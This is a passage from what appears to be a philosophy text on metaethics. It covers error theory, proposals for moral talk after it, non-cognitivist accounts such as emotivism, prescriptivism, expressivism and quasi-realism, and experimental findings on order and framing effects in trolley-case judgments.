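1. If any moral claims are true, then some extremely counterintuitive ones are true.
2. Error theorists don't have to accept those claims.
3. Error theorists do have to accept other counterintuitive claims, such as that it is not true that the Holocaust was morally wrong.
4. So error theory's consequences for morality are not much worse than those of its rivals.
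5. Error theory has advantages elsewhere, because it requires no mysterious properties and no account of how we detect them.
6. Therefore its consequences for morality are not a sufficient reason to reject it.

Premise 2 depends on a solution to the puzzle about negation. Error theorists must deny that pushing the man is wrong, but they can also deny that it is permissible. They can also deny that B is worse than A without saying that B is at least as good. Cowie thinks it is worse to credit something with a moral property it seems not to have than to deny that anything has moral properties. He also rejects the objection that error theory conflicts with far more of our beliefs, because he thinks the number of conflicts isn't what matters. For example, a theory on which cottage cheese, cream cheese and burger cheese are not really cheese is less absurd than one on which the moon is cheese.

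Kahn (2025), in *An Erroneous Argument for Error Theory*, rejects premises 1 and 2. One of his objections is that Cowie misstates what follows from giving up a general principle. If more welfare is not always better in equal populations of the same size, it follows only that there is some exception, not that more welfare is never better. This is a fair criticism of Cowie's presentation, but it doesn't affect Parfit's paradox when we give it particular numbers, because the verdicts are then about three specific populations and it is clear what denying each one involves.

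Kahn also argues that these conflicts carry far less weight than a conflict with the belief that the Holocaust was wrong. Ordinary people have firm views about the Holocaust, but they won't understand one of Arrhenius's conditions the first time they see it. He adds that failing to see why Kamm's distinction matters isn't the same as seeing that it doesn't. We have a clear sense that the day of the week is irrelevant, but hardly any sense of how important a technical distinction about causes should be.

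Kahn's objection to premise 2 is that error theorists accept a matching claim for every counterintuitive claim their opponents accept. If an objectivist has to say that pushing the man is permissible, the error theorist has to say that it is not the case that pushing him is impermissible. Kahn thinks that is just as hard to believe. Error theorists also have to say that it is not the case that the Holocaust was impermissible, and objectivists don't.

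Cowie and Kahn's underlying disagreement is about whether a bare denial is as bad as a positive claim. Cowie is right that they differ somewhat, since "It isn't true that pushing him is wrong" doesn't give anyone permission to push. But this helps error theorists less than he suggests. In Parfit's paradox, they can keep the first verdict, that A+ is not worse than A, but only because they think nothing is worse than anything else. They have to reject the second and third verdicts, while everyone else has to reject only one of the three, or transitivity.

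Using paradoxes to support error theory has a more basic problem. Inconsistent verdicts show that at least one verdict is mistaken, and objectivists already believe that people make moral mistakes. Cowie grants that his argument won't persuade someone who objects that error theory conflicts with the moral truth, whatever that turns out to be. The paradoxes give us good reason to be less confident when we compare populations of different sizes, but none of them gives us reason to doubt Sampson's verdict that it is wrong to burn someone alive for the reading light.

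### What an error theorist can learn from a case

Someone who accepts error theory can't use a thought experiment to establish a moral truth, and refuting a moral principle becomes trivial. On this view, the principle that the right to life always takes precedence is untrue because there are no moral rights, so the violinist thought experiment isn't needed to refute it.

Error theorists can still use a case to work out what a moral view implies. An atheist can show that a doctrine about God's power conflicts with another about human freedom without believing either. Similarly, an error theorist can agree with Thomson that her opponents' principle would require you to stay connected for nine years, and that someone who finds this outrageous can't consistently accept the principle, since both points are matters of logic. Parfit's paradox also shows something about logic, namely that no ranking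 of the three populations is consistent with all of our verdicts.

Error theorists have a reason to care whether their moral views are consistent, even though they think none of them is true. As Carlsmith's example of the suit showed, nobody can follow a policy that contradicts itself. Suppose a government wants to increase its population without making it worse, and ranks A+ below B, B below A, and A+ not below A. It can't use this ranking to decide what to aim for. Like anyone else, error theorists can also use verdicts to discover what people want and what they would fight to prevent.

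### Five proposals for life after error theory

Error theorists disagree about whether to keep moral talk, and in what form. Nobody worried about what to do with talk of phlogiston once chemists stopped believing in it. McPherson and Plunkett (2025) suggest in *After Metaethics* that the question seems more urgent for morality because moral thought is so central to our lives. Moral talk helps people cooperate, settle disputes and resist temptation.

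Anyone who thinks that no claim about what people should do is true has trouble saying what you should do if you come to believe error theory. As Streumer observes in IAI's *What If There's Nothing You Should Do?*, on this view there is nothing you should do. Svoboda avoids this difficulty by limiting error theory to morality, which leaves room for practical advice based on what people want. Williams, in *Revolutionary Normative Subjectivism*, accepts the broader theory and instead asks the factual question of which way of talking would best promote error theorists' actual desires.

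| Proposal | What a person does by saying "You may unplug yourself" |
|---|---|
| Abandon moral talk | Nothing, because they no longer say it |
| Keep it as it is | States a belief that they reject when they are doing philosophy |
| Treat it as fiction | Says what is true in a moral story, or pretends to assert something |
| Turn it into reports | Reports a desire, or a belief about how to satisfy one |
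| Turn it into expression | Expresses an attitude, such as approval of your leaving |

Richard Garner recommends abandoning moral talk, partly because he thinks it inflames disputes. If we did, Thomson could no longer ask whether you have to stay with the violinist, but she could still ask whether you would stay, whether you would vote for a law that made people stay, and whether you would help to drag someone back to the bed. These questions have true answers, and an imagined case is a good way to find them. She could also keep part of her distinction between indecency and injustice, as the difference between behavior you would merely dislike and behavior you would use force to stop. Svoboda doubts that habits and preferences could replace judgments about fairness when people have to share scarce resources, so the answers might not be enough to settle a real dispute about kidneys.

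Olson would rather keep moral talk unchanged. He thinks people can hold ordinary moral beliefs in everyday life and set them aside in philosophical discussions. On his view, the belief that stealing is wrong is useful because it reminds a tempted person how much they dislike stealing. This approach preserves the logic of moral arguments completely. But it fits thought experiments badly, because most people encounter the violinist case in a philosophical discussion, where Olson expects them to remember that no verdict is true. They would have to forget the theory to react to the story, then recall it to interpret their reaction.

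Error theorists may be unable to give verdicts on moral thought experiments, because accepting that no moral claim is true may have removed their moral beliefs. Suikkanen (2013), in *Moral Error Theory and the Belief Problem*, points out that if you believe it is raining and then see the sun shining, you stop believing it. Some error theorists report that they still have their moral beliefs, and others that they have lost them. Those who have lost them can only report what they used to think about a case.

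Joyce proposes that we treat morality as a useful fiction. On one version of fictionalism, "You may unplug yourself" means that you may do so according to a moral story. Thought experiments then show what the story implies. Where it doesn't settle a case, as it surely doesn't with people-seeds, its users can decide how it continues. The drawback, as Olson argues, is that a utilitarian and Thomson may be following different stories, in which case both can be right about Footbridge and they no longer disagree.

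On the other version of fictionalism, which Joyce favors, people only pretend to assert moral claims. Olson objects that nobody is inconsistent merely because they pretend to assert two incompatible things. An actor who plays a saint and then a murderer, for example, is not being inconsistent. Fictionalists could agree to keep their pretense consistent, and use cases to check that it is. But Joyce wants the fiction to strengthen people's self-control, and it might do that less well if they had to revise it for every new trolley case. A fictionalist therefore has a practical reason to ignore far-fetched cases.

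Under Williams's proposal, you first decide what you want moral talk to achieve, such as less conflict or more happiness for everyone. "Giving to effective charities is right" then reports your belief that such giving helps to achieve it. A thought experiment can help with the decision. If you want moral talk to promote total happiness and are then appalled by the population of 102,400, you have learned that you want something else as well. Once you have decided, your gut reaction to the violinist carries no special weight, because social scientists would have to work out whether letting people disconnect themselves promotes what you want. Two people who seem to disagree about whether disconnecting is right actually disagree only if they have the same aim.

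Svoboda wants people to stop stating moral beliefs and start expressing attitudes. People might replace "Donating to charity is obligatory" with "Hooray for donating to charity!", or keep the old words and use them to express approval. This would make error theorists non-cognitivists by choice. If you approve of unplugging the violinist and the hospital director disapproves, your attitudes clash even though neither of you has said anything true or false, so the case could still bring out a real disagreement. It is harder to see how an attitude could serve as a premise in Thomson's argument. Svoboda thinks reformers have an easier task here than philosophers who say that moral language already works this way, because a proposal for a new language doesn't have to fit everything people do with the old one. But if reformers want to keep using cases to refute principles, their new language will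 need a rule that makes it a mistake to approve of a principle and disapprove of what it implies.

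## Non-cognitivism: verdicts as attitudes, prescriptions and plans

Svoboda wants people who no longer believe in moral truth to start using moral words to express attitudes. Non-cognitivists think everyone already uses them that way, and psychologists have since tried to test this claim. On the non-cognitivist view, someone who says "It is wrong to unplug yourself from the violinist" is expressing an attitude rather than trying to describe the world, so there is no error to correct.

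The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* attributes two claims to typical non-cognitivists. The first is that moral sentences do not ascribe properties to things and are not true or false in any substantial sense. The second is that the state of mind a moral sentence expresses is more like a desire, or like approval or disapproval, than like a belief. Most current non-cognitivists soften these claims. They may allow that moral sentences also convey some factual information, or that we can call them true in an undemanding sense.

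### From exclamation marks to plans

Ayer (1936) came to non-cognitivism in *Language, Truth and Logic* because moral claims seemed to be exceptions to his theory of meaning. He held that a sentence that is not true by definition has literal meaning only if observation could count for or against it. He considered translating moral claims into claims about happiness or people's feelings, which we can observe. But a man who admits that he sometimes approves of what is wrong does not contradict himself, as he would if calling an act right only meant that he approved of it. Ayer concluded that "wrong" adds nothing to the factual content of a sentence. Speakers use it to express their feelings and to arouse similar ones in others, sometimes with the force of a command. "It is your duty to tell the truth" has much of that force, "You ought to tell the truth" has less, and "It is good to tell the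 truth" is little more than a suggestion.

This view is called emotivism. Charles Stevenson, its other leading defender, held that moral words also have some descriptive meaning, and he explained what people are doing when they disagree about morality.

R. M. Hare wanted to show that moral thinking is more rational than emotivism suggests. In his prescriptivism, a moral sentence is a universal prescription. Someone who says that you ought to stay with the violinist also prescribes staying for anyone in a relevantly similar situation, at any time and place, themselves included, whereas "Shut the door" commits the speaker to nothing about other doors. Hare supported his view with an imagined case about missionaries and cannibals, which he took to show that we translate a foreign word as "good" mainly because its users rely on it to guide their choices, even if they apply it to very different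 things than we do.

Allan Gibbard and Simon Blackburn are expressivists, who explain the meaning of moral words by the states of mind those words express. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, treats questions about what we ought to do as questions about what to do, and the answers as something like plans. To think an act wrong is, roughly, to think it warrants guilt in the person who does it and resentment in other people. We can't choose our feelings, but Gibbard thinks our judgments about them work much as plans do. If you take a piece of cake somebody else was hoping for, they may feel resentment at first, but it may fade when they reflect that you had as much right to the cake as they did.

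Blackburn calls his project quasi-realism. He begins with attitudes, as the others do, and tries to show that we are still entitled to talk about moral truth and error much as objectivists do.

| | What a person does by saying "It is wrong to unplug yourself" |
|---|---|
| Ayer | Expresses disapproval of unplugging, and stirs up the same feeling in others |
| Stevenson | Expresses disapproval, perhaps while also describing the act, and tries to bring the listener round |
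| Hare | Prescribes that nobody in a relevantly similar situation unplug themselves |
| Gibbard | Expresses something like a plan to feel guilty for unplugging and to resent others who do it |
| Blackburn | Expresses disapproval, which the person may also call a belief, and call true |

### The argument from motivation

Subjectivists point out that people who judge an act to be wrong usually feel some reluctance to do it. Non-cognitivists use a stricter version of this observation to argue that such a judgment is not simply a belief:

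1. Anyone who judges that an act is wrong must have some motivation not to do it, whatever else they want.
2. A belief cannot motivate anyone without the help of a separate desire.
3. Therefore judging that an act is wrong is not just having a belief, and must consist at least partly in a desire-like attitude.

Suppose a man tells you that it would be wrong to unplug himself from the violinist, then pulls out the tube without hesitation. You would probably doubt that he meant what he said, and premise 1 explains why. But some people seem to know that they are doing wrong and not to care. Hare replied that these "amoralists" use "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. Critics doubt that this is true of all of them. Another reply is that a sentence can express an attitude the speaker lacks, as when someone apologizes without feeling sorry. This may account for what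 amoralists say, but not for what they think, since we would not describe someone who felt nothing as *being* sorry.

Non-cognitivists could make the weaker claim, which is much easier to believe, that moral judgments motivate rational people, or that they normally motivate people. But if a moral judgment can exist without the motivation, it could be a belief that usually comes with a suitable desire, so it no longer follows that moral judgments are not beliefs.

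Some philosophers also dispute premise 2, because they think beliefs about what is right can motivate us by themselves. Even someone who accepts the premise may not need non-cognitivism, because simple subjectivism can also explain the motivation. The argument therefore supports non-cognitivism less strongly than its defenders hoped. They have a simple explanation of moral motivation, but amoralists may be counterexamples to the version of premise 1 that would rule out every other explanation.

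### Disagreement in attitude

Moore had argued that simple subjectivism leaves people with nothing to argue about when one says that thrift is a virtue and another that it is a vice. Ayer accepted that his own theory had the same result, since two expressions of feeling don't contradict each other either. He held that people never really dispute about values. When they seem to, they are arguing about facts, such as what someone intended or what an action will lead to.

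Stevenson gave a better answer by distinguishing two kinds of disagreement. People disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, and in *attitude* when they favor incompatible things. You want the tube taken out and the hospital director wants it left in. You could agree on every fact, including the violinist's prognosis and the risk to your health, and still disagree in attitude. Each of you would then have a reason to try to change the other's mind. Your "I'm hungry" and the director's "I'm not" do not conflict in this way. Stevenson thought that moral disputes typically involve both kinds of disagreement.

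Non-cognitivists can therefore easily explain the disagreement on Moral Twin Earth. The Earthling favors pushing the man off the bridge and the Twin Earthling opposes it, whatever properties regulate their use of "right". But attitudes about how to spend an evening also clash, and Enoch uses his coin-toss argument to challenge non-cognitivists to explain what makes an attitude a moral one. Lenman (2014) proposes in *Gibbardian Humility* that "Torture is wrong" expresses an unwillingness to accept any moral code for one's community that permits torture. Someone with that attitude has a position on how everyone should live, and could hardly agree to settle the matter by tossing a coin.

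### The Frege-Geach problem

People often use moral words without expressing any approval or disapproval. Take a shortened version of Thomson's argument:

1. If unplugging yourself is permissible, then a right to life does not include the use of another person's body.
2. Unplugging yourself is permissible.
3. Therefore a right to life does not include the use of another person's body.

This argument looks plainly valid. On a simple emotivist account, someone who asserts premise 2 is expressing approval of unplugging, or at least tolerance of it. Yet the hospital director, who is appalled by the idea, can sincerely assert premise 1, so the words "unplugging yourself is permissible" don't express any such attitude in that premise. If the words mean one thing in premise 1 and another in premise 2, the argument equivocates, as this one does on "bank": if Sam is at the bank, his feet are in the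 river; Sam is at the bank, cashing a check; therefore his feet are in the river.

The philosopher Peter Geach raised this problem in 1965 with an argument about tormenting a cat. He credited the logician Gottlob Frege with the underlying point that a thought can have the same content whether or not anyone asserts it.

Any argument from a case is vulnerable to this problem. A verdict about the violinist refutes a principle only if another premise connects the two, and that premise usually contains the verdict in an "if" clause or after a "not". Philosophers also have to suppose things they reject, as Thomson does when she asks what her opponents' principle would imply. Unless moral words keep their meaning in such sentences, the director could accept premises 1 and 2 and reject the conclusion without making a logical mistake. A non-cognitivist would then be worse off than an error theorist,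 who can at least use a case to show that somebody's views are inconsistent.

Hare pointed out that sentences can stand in something like logical relations without being true or false. "If it is raining, take an umbrella" and "It is raining" together support "Take an umbrella". This is a useful start, but the "if" clause in the example states a fact. A command can't go there, as in "If take an umbrella, it is raining", although a moral verdict can, as in "If unplugging yourself is wrong, the director is right".

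In 1984 Blackburn suggested that a moral conditional expresses an attitude toward other attitudes. On this account, someone who asserts premise 1 approves of one attitude following on another, so that anyone who accepts unplugging also rejects the idea that a right to life includes the use of somebody else's body. A person who accepts both premises but not the conclusion fails to live up to a combination of attitudes they endorse, and has what Blackburn calls "a fractured sensibility". Critics reply that this is a different fault from inconsistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* compares it to saying "It is raining but I don't believe that it is", which is self-defeating to say but could easily be true.

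Some non-cognitivists hoped to rely on the idea that calling a sentence true is just a way of asserting it. Moral sentences could then be true, and the ordinary logic of truth might explain how they work inside longer sentences. James Dreier responded with an example in which people who used to shout "Hiyo, Bob!" to get Bob's attention begin to say "Bob is hiyo" for the same purpose. The new sentence is grammatical, and we know what people use it for, but we still don't know what "If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about" means. The example suggests that non-cognitivists have to explain what the longer sentences express, and can't just observe that they are grammatical.

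### Gibbard's answer and the trouble with "not"

Gibbard's solution relies on the fact that plans can be inconsistent. Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, illustrate this with someone who has decided to court a woman, and is thereby committed to having no intention that is inconsistent with courting her. Gibbard extends this idea to moral judgments in general:

1. Imagine a complete description of how the world might be, paired with a complete plan that covers every situation anyone could be in. No real person has such a plan, but your actual beliefs and plans are compatible with some of these pairs and not with others.
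2. The content of a judgment is given by the pairs it rules out. "It is raining" rules out every pair in which the world is dry. "Unplugging yourself is permissible" rules out every pair in which the plan forbids unplugging.
3. An "if" sentence rules out the pairs that fit its first part but not its second.
4. An argument is valid if every pair that fits its conclusion badly has already been ruled out by one of its premises.

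To apply this to Thomson's argument, we can treat a plan as giving the violinist a right to your body if it says to resent people who withhold their bodies from him, as we resent an injustice. There are then four kinds of plan:

| Does the plan permit unplugging? | Does it treat a right to life as including the use of another's body? | Which premise rules it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Neither |
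| Yes | Yes | Premise 1 |
| No | No | Premise 2 |
| No | Yes | Premise 2 |

Only the plans in the top row fit both premises, and they all fit the conclusion. The director can accept premise 1 because it is consistent with two kinds of plan that forbid unplugging. The words "unplugging yourself is permissible" also make the same contribution to both premises, separating the plans that permit unplugging from those that forbid it.

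This is an elegant solution, but the table assumes that no plan can both permit unplugging and forbid it. Non-cognitivists have found that surprisingly hard to explain. A "not" can go in three places in the sentence "You think that unplugging is wrong", and an account that uses only disapproval has room for two of them:

| What you think | The attitude |
|---|---|
| You do not think that unplugging is wrong | You do not disapprove of unplugging |
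| You think that not unplugging is wrong | You disapprove of not unplugging |
| You think that unplugging is not wrong | ? |

Thomson's verdict belongs in the bottom row. It can't just be a lack of disapproval of unplugging, because people who have never heard of the violinist lack that disapproval too. Nor can it be disapproval of staying, since she thinks it would be very kind of you to stay. A non-cognitivist could say that it expresses a further attitude, such as tolerance, but would then have to explain, rather than assume, why tolerating an act is inconsistent with disapproving of it. In the clearest examples of inconsistency, somebody has the *same* attitude toward two things that can't both be so, as when they believe that it is raining and that it isn't. But tolerance and disapproval are different attitudes toward one thing.

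Gibbard says that to believe an act is okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it. This distinguishes Thomson from somebody who hasn't made up their mind, but ruling out a preference is also a new attitude, and we still need to explain why it conflicts with having the preference. Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, argues that neither Gibbard nor his main rivals have explained the inconsistency, and defends what he considers the only adequate solution. One way to make room for the missing "not" is to divide disapproval into two parts. Thinking that unplugging is wrong could be favoring blaming people for it, and thinking that it is not wrong could be favoring *not* blaming them, so the two thoughts would be the same attitude toward incompatible things.

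*Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem* instead traces the difficulty to a hidden structure in words such as "required", "permitted" and "forbidden", and argues that some uses of "good" don't raise it. Even if expressivism doesn't cause the difficulty, an expressivist who wants to use the violinist case still has to account for that structure, because Thomson's verdict is about what is permitted.

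Another worry for non-cognitivists concerns inferences from moral premises to factual conclusions. Suppose you believe that if an act is wrong, George will do it. You then come to disapprove of hitting Sam, and infer that George will hit him. If non-cognitivists are right, a change in your attitudes has led you to a new belief about George, which looks like wishful thinking. Some philosophers think that a solution to the Frege-Geach problem would also solve this one. Mark van Roojen replies that logic only rules out certain combinations of mental states and doesn't determine which state to give up. We can check beliefs about George against the evidence, but it is less clear what should guide us when one of the conflicting states is an attitude.

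### What each version makes of a case

According to Ayer, moral argument is possible only between people who share values. You can show an opponent that they have the facts wrong, or that an act belongs to a type they already condemn. If they still disagree, "we finally resort to mere abuse". The violinist case fits this account fairly well. Ayer would say that Thomson has exposed an inconsistency in her opponents' attitudes, and that nothing could show which attitude to keep. But this assumes that attitudes can be inconsistent even though they are neither true nor false, and only his successors tried to explain how.

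Hare asks what you could prescribe from every position in the violinist story. You may like the rule that people in your place can unplug themselves, but you have to prescribe it even for the case in which you have the failing kidneys. His theory also explains why philosophers look for a difference between Switch and Footbridge. Anyone who prescribes turning the trolley but forbids pushing the man has to treat all relevantly similar cases the same way, and so has to decide which similarities are relevant.

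Intuitions have no authority in this procedure, and Hare dismissed appeals to them as arguments from received opinion. He thought we acquire our moral intuitions through upbringing, and a good upbringing prepares us for situations we are likely to meet. An intuition about a kidnapped kidney donor is therefore a habit applied far outside the conditions it was meant for. Hare was willing to consider fantastic cases, but he thought we should answer them by critical thinking and give up any intuition that conflicts with the answer.

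Hare claimed to need only "logic and the facts", and believed that people who fully imagined everyone's preferences would become utilitarians. If so, his method probably goes against Thomson, since the violinist's preference for living is likely to outweigh yours for nine months of freedom. Lenman (2015), in *Scepticism about Intuition*, doubts that logic and facts alone can decide moral questions. It seems that the hospital director could prescribe staying, and Thomson the freedom to leave, from every position without either of them making a logical or factual mistake.

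Gibbard holds that judging an imagined case is planning for it. In one of his examples, two canoes have capsized, and a father on the riverbank can save either his own daughter or two strangers' children who are nearer. If you judge that he ought to save his daughter, you have in effect planned to save yours if you are ever in his position. Some critics find it implausible that we make plans for being other people. Gibbard accepts that many of these plans are for "wild" contingencies, and speaks of planning what to prefer if you are Brutus on the Ides of March.

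Plans have to start from judgments that we don't justify further. Someone going to the store for cigarettes may explain that they enjoy smoking, and have nothing to add when asked why enjoyment counts in favor of doing something. Gibbard calls a confident judgment with no further grounds a *de facto* intuition, and psychologists can discover which ones we have. To treat it as an intuition *de jure* is to plan to rely on it. He argues that we must rely on some of them, because nobody can plan over time if they give no weight today to what they found obvious yesterday. This is a good reason to trust intuitions in general, but it doesn't show that you should trust your reaction to the violinist.

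Gibbard also differs from the idealised subjectivists. "Under ideal conditions I would judge that the father ought to save his daughter" is a psychological claim, and for Firth or Lewis a claim of roughly that kind makes a moral judgment true. Gibbard thinks that to conclude that the father ought to save her, you also need a plan to trust judgments made in those conditions, which you adopt by calling them ideal.

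Why should plans for situations that will never arise be consistent? Gibbard's answer is that inconsistent plans cannot all belong to any complete plan for living. He illustrates the cost with a puzzle from Richard Zeckhauser. You are forced to play Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber pistol, and can pay to remove it. Then suppose that there are four bullets and you can pay to remove just one. Most people would pay less the second time. Now compare a game in two stages:

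1. You play with three bullets and cannot remove any, so your chance of surviving is 1/2.
2. If you survive, you play with two bullets, but you can pay to remove both. Your chance of surviving this stage is 2/3 if you don't pay and 1 if you do.

Your overall chance of survival is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 without paying and 1/2 with paying, as in the four-bullet game. So it seems you should pay the same in both games. But you would surely pay more to empty a pistol of two bullets than of one, so you should pay *more* in the four-bullet game than in the one-bullet game. Gibbard gives up the common verdict, but admits that experts disagree. No complete plan includes every judgment that seemed obvious, so you have to give up at least one.

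Lenman makes intuitions even less mysterious by treating them as a kind of desire. On his view, your intuition that murder is wrong is an unwillingness to accept any set of rules, for yourself or for any community, that doesn't prohibit murder. Moral inquiry is then an attempt to make such desires cohere, first within one person and then between people who have to live together. In the trolley cases, we feel that there is an important difference between Switch and Footbridge, and we look for a rationale that we are prepared to stand by. If we go long enough without finding one, we may revise a verdict, as Thomson did.

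The American judge Richard Posner thinks such projects are futile, and complains that nobody has "settled or reliable intuitions" about anything as bizarre as the violinist. He adds that pregnancy doesn't confine women to bed, that a fetus is no stranger to its mother, and that abortion is active killing. Lenman observes that in making these points Posner has begun to do moral philosophy himself. Lenman also accepts an uncomfortable consequence of his own view, which is that moral inquiry is a kind of politics in which people seek rules they can all accept. He can still prefer arguments to bullying, and conversations that include everyone to those that don't, but these preferences are themselves moral intuitions. An agreement about kidneys that left the violinist and the donors out of the conversation could be perfectly coherent, and Lenman would still reject it.

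### Blackburn's truth and Egan's problem

Quasi-realists want to keep more of ordinary moral thought than this. Blackburn can say that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, because he also disapproves of cruelty in imagined worlds where nobody shares his disapproval. And if "It is true that cruelty is wrong" means no more than "Cruelty is wrong", he can call moral claims true.

Street thinks this success is a problem for quasi-realists, because if they talk about independent moral truths just as objectivists do, her Darwinian dilemma applies to them too. Lenman reports Gibbard's reply that quasi-realists should imitate only a "tempered" realism. This kind of realism includes standards for when to trust a moral judgment but doesn't treat the judgment as an instrument reading of separate facts.

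The thought "I might be wrong" is harder for non-cognitivists to explain. Blackburn admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence, and knows that he could have more of each. So for him, worrying that a moral opinion is mistaken means worrying that he would abandon it if he improved in these ways. If a correct judgment is one that would survive such improvement, a calm and well-informed reaction to the violinist case is some evidence of which judgment would survive. Valencia Pacheco (2023), in *Expressivism and Moral Epistemology*, argues along these lines that expressivists can explain what it is for moral judgments to be reliable.

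Andy Egan's *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) presents a case that this account seems unable to handle. Suppose you think you may unplug yourself and the hospital director thinks you may not. Suppose also that each of you would keep your opinion through every change that you yourself would consider an improvement.

1. On Blackburn's account, your opinion could be mistaken only if some improvement would lead you to give it up.
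2. No change that you would regard as an improvement would do so.
3. So you cannot make sense of the idea that your opinion is mistaken.
4. You can easily make sense of the idea that the director's equally stable opinion is mistaken, because you disagree with it.
5. Therefore you have to regard yourself as immune to a kind of error that he can make.

Blackburn himself had said that it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt oneself from the possibility of error. He replies that Egan confuses what *is* an improvement with what you would *regard* as one. If your standards are so poor that you would reject a real improvement, a stable opinion could be wrong. This blocks the step from line 2 to line 3. But you have to use your current standards to judge whether a change is a real improvement, and Lenman suspects that the worry survives when everyone you admire, or could come to admire, agrees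 with you.

In practice you can never be certain that your opinion would survive every improvement, so you always have some reason for humility. Lenman adds that smugness is a vice in how people conduct disagreements. Its opposite is a craven lack of confidence, and you can avoid both by listening as carefully as you expect others to. This is sensible practical advice, but it doesn't restore the thought that Egan says is missing. An objectivist can easily think that they could still be wrong even after perfect reflection.

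Gamester (2021), in *Fallibility without Facts*, gives up the claim that the director must be the one in error. He thinks that when two reasonable outlooks fundamentally disagree, it can be indeterminate which judgment is correct. This removes the asymmetry between you and the director, but a quasi-realist who accepts it can no longer say everything most objectivists say, because most objectivists would insist that either you may unplug yourself or you may not. On Gamester's view, if you and the director are both reasonable and no improvement would bring you to agree, there may be no determinate answer for us to find by considering the violinist case.

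## Whether verdicts on imagined cases are reliable and carry over to real ones

Even if there is a determinate answer about the violinist, people may not be good at finding it. If your verdict depended on which story you read first, it would be poor evidence of a moral fact, and not much better as evidence of your own values or your society's code. Since the early 2000s, philosophers and psychologists have run many experiments, most of them using trolley cases, to find out how much verdicts depend on things like the order of the stories.

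### The order of the cases

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) showed pairs of scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, academics in other fields, and people outside universities. One pair was Switch and Footbridge. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 54 percent gave the two acts the same moral rating, compared with 73 percent of those who saw Footbridge first. The figures for the other two groups were almost the same.

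The order of the cases mostly changed verdicts on Switch, the case of turning the trolley. People tend to judge turning the trolley more harshly if they have just condemned pushing the man, but most people who have just approved of turning the trolley still condemn pushing.

Earlier experiments had found similar effects in people with no training in philosophy, and many philosophers replied that they, unlike the participants, were experts. As Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich observed in 2013, this defense works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better. In the 2012 study, philosophers' intuitions were neither different nor better.

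The same researchers then tested expertise under conditions meant to favor it. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged Switch and either Push or Drop. In Push, you shove a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of a runaway boxcar. In Drop, you pull a lever that drops someone through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

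| Case | Average rating when it came first | Average rating when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

So on average, turning the boxcar was slightly good if people considered it first and slightly bad if they considered it second.

Half of the participants were told to reflect, consider arguments on both sides, and imagine other versions of the case, and they had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others and were more likely to distinguish between the two cases, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. Order also affected philosophers as much as everyone else, including the 40 percent of philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share who rated both cases the same was 26 percent when Switch came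 first and 56 percent when it came second. That comparison included only 99 people, so it doesn't show that order affects specialists more than other philosophers, but it gives no sign that order affects them less.

An order effect can come from learning rather than error. Someone who becomes less comfortable with Switch after thinking about Footbridge may have noticed that both acts kill a person who was in no danger. The participants rated each case before they saw the next one, so their rating of the first case couldn't reflect anything they learned from the second. But if everyone learned the same thing from the cases, people who had seen both should end up with similar views whatever the order.

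The two studies differ on whether the order of cases also changes philosophers' principles. Both asked participants about a version of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means of saving others is worse than harming them as a side effect. In 2012, 62 percent of philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who had seen Footbridge first. Like Leila, they seemed to be choosing principles to match the verdicts they had already given. In 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There is therefore good evidence that the order of cases changes philosophers' verdicts, but only weak evidence that it changes their principles.

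### Wording and extra options

The 2015 study also included a problem made famous by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An unusual disease will kill 800 people unless you act. Program A will save 200 of them. Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programs described in terms of deaths, so that 600 people will die under Program A.

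In this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32 percent of philosophers chose the risky program when the description was about saving people, and 79 percent when it was about people dying. For the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 percent. This effect of wording is more troubling than the order effect, because nobody could have learned anything relevant from the change of wording. People may hear "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", which would make the safe program look better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have affected the second problem people saw as much as the first, but it had less effect on the second.

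Philosophers do better with some other kinds of wording. Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports a preregistered study of five framing effects in moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, a shark is heading for five swimmers, and Carl can divert it by making a noise, but it will then kill a fisherman. Some participants read that Carl should make the noise, "which will result in" the five being saved. Others read the same sentence ending with the fisherman being killed. The difference clearly affected laypeople but not philosophers. By a strict statistical standard, only the disease problem showed a framing effect in philosophers. Across all five scenarios together, though, framing did affect philosophers, and the effect was not significantly smaller than in laypeople. The researchers also acknowledge some reason to doubt the result for the shark case.

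The order in which cases are presented can change even the verdict on Footbridge, which usually varies little. Wiegmann, Horvath and Karina Meyer gave ethicists a version with nine people on the track, along with a case that offered six options, including pushing one person, dropping two through a trapdoor, and redirecting another train that would kill four. Thirty-two percent of the ethicists accepted pushing the man when Footbridge came first, compared with 55 percent when it came after the six-option case.

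Later studies have not confirmed every reported effect. Pölzler and Paulo (2021) note in *Thought experiments and experimental ethics* that other researchers failed to replicate some studies in which disgust made moral judgments harsher, and some in which men and women judged trolley cases differently. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich had reported that philosophers answer differently when a case is about "you" than when it is about somebody else, but Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in a large sample. The evidence for the effects of order and of the disease wording is much stronger.

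### Trolleys around the world

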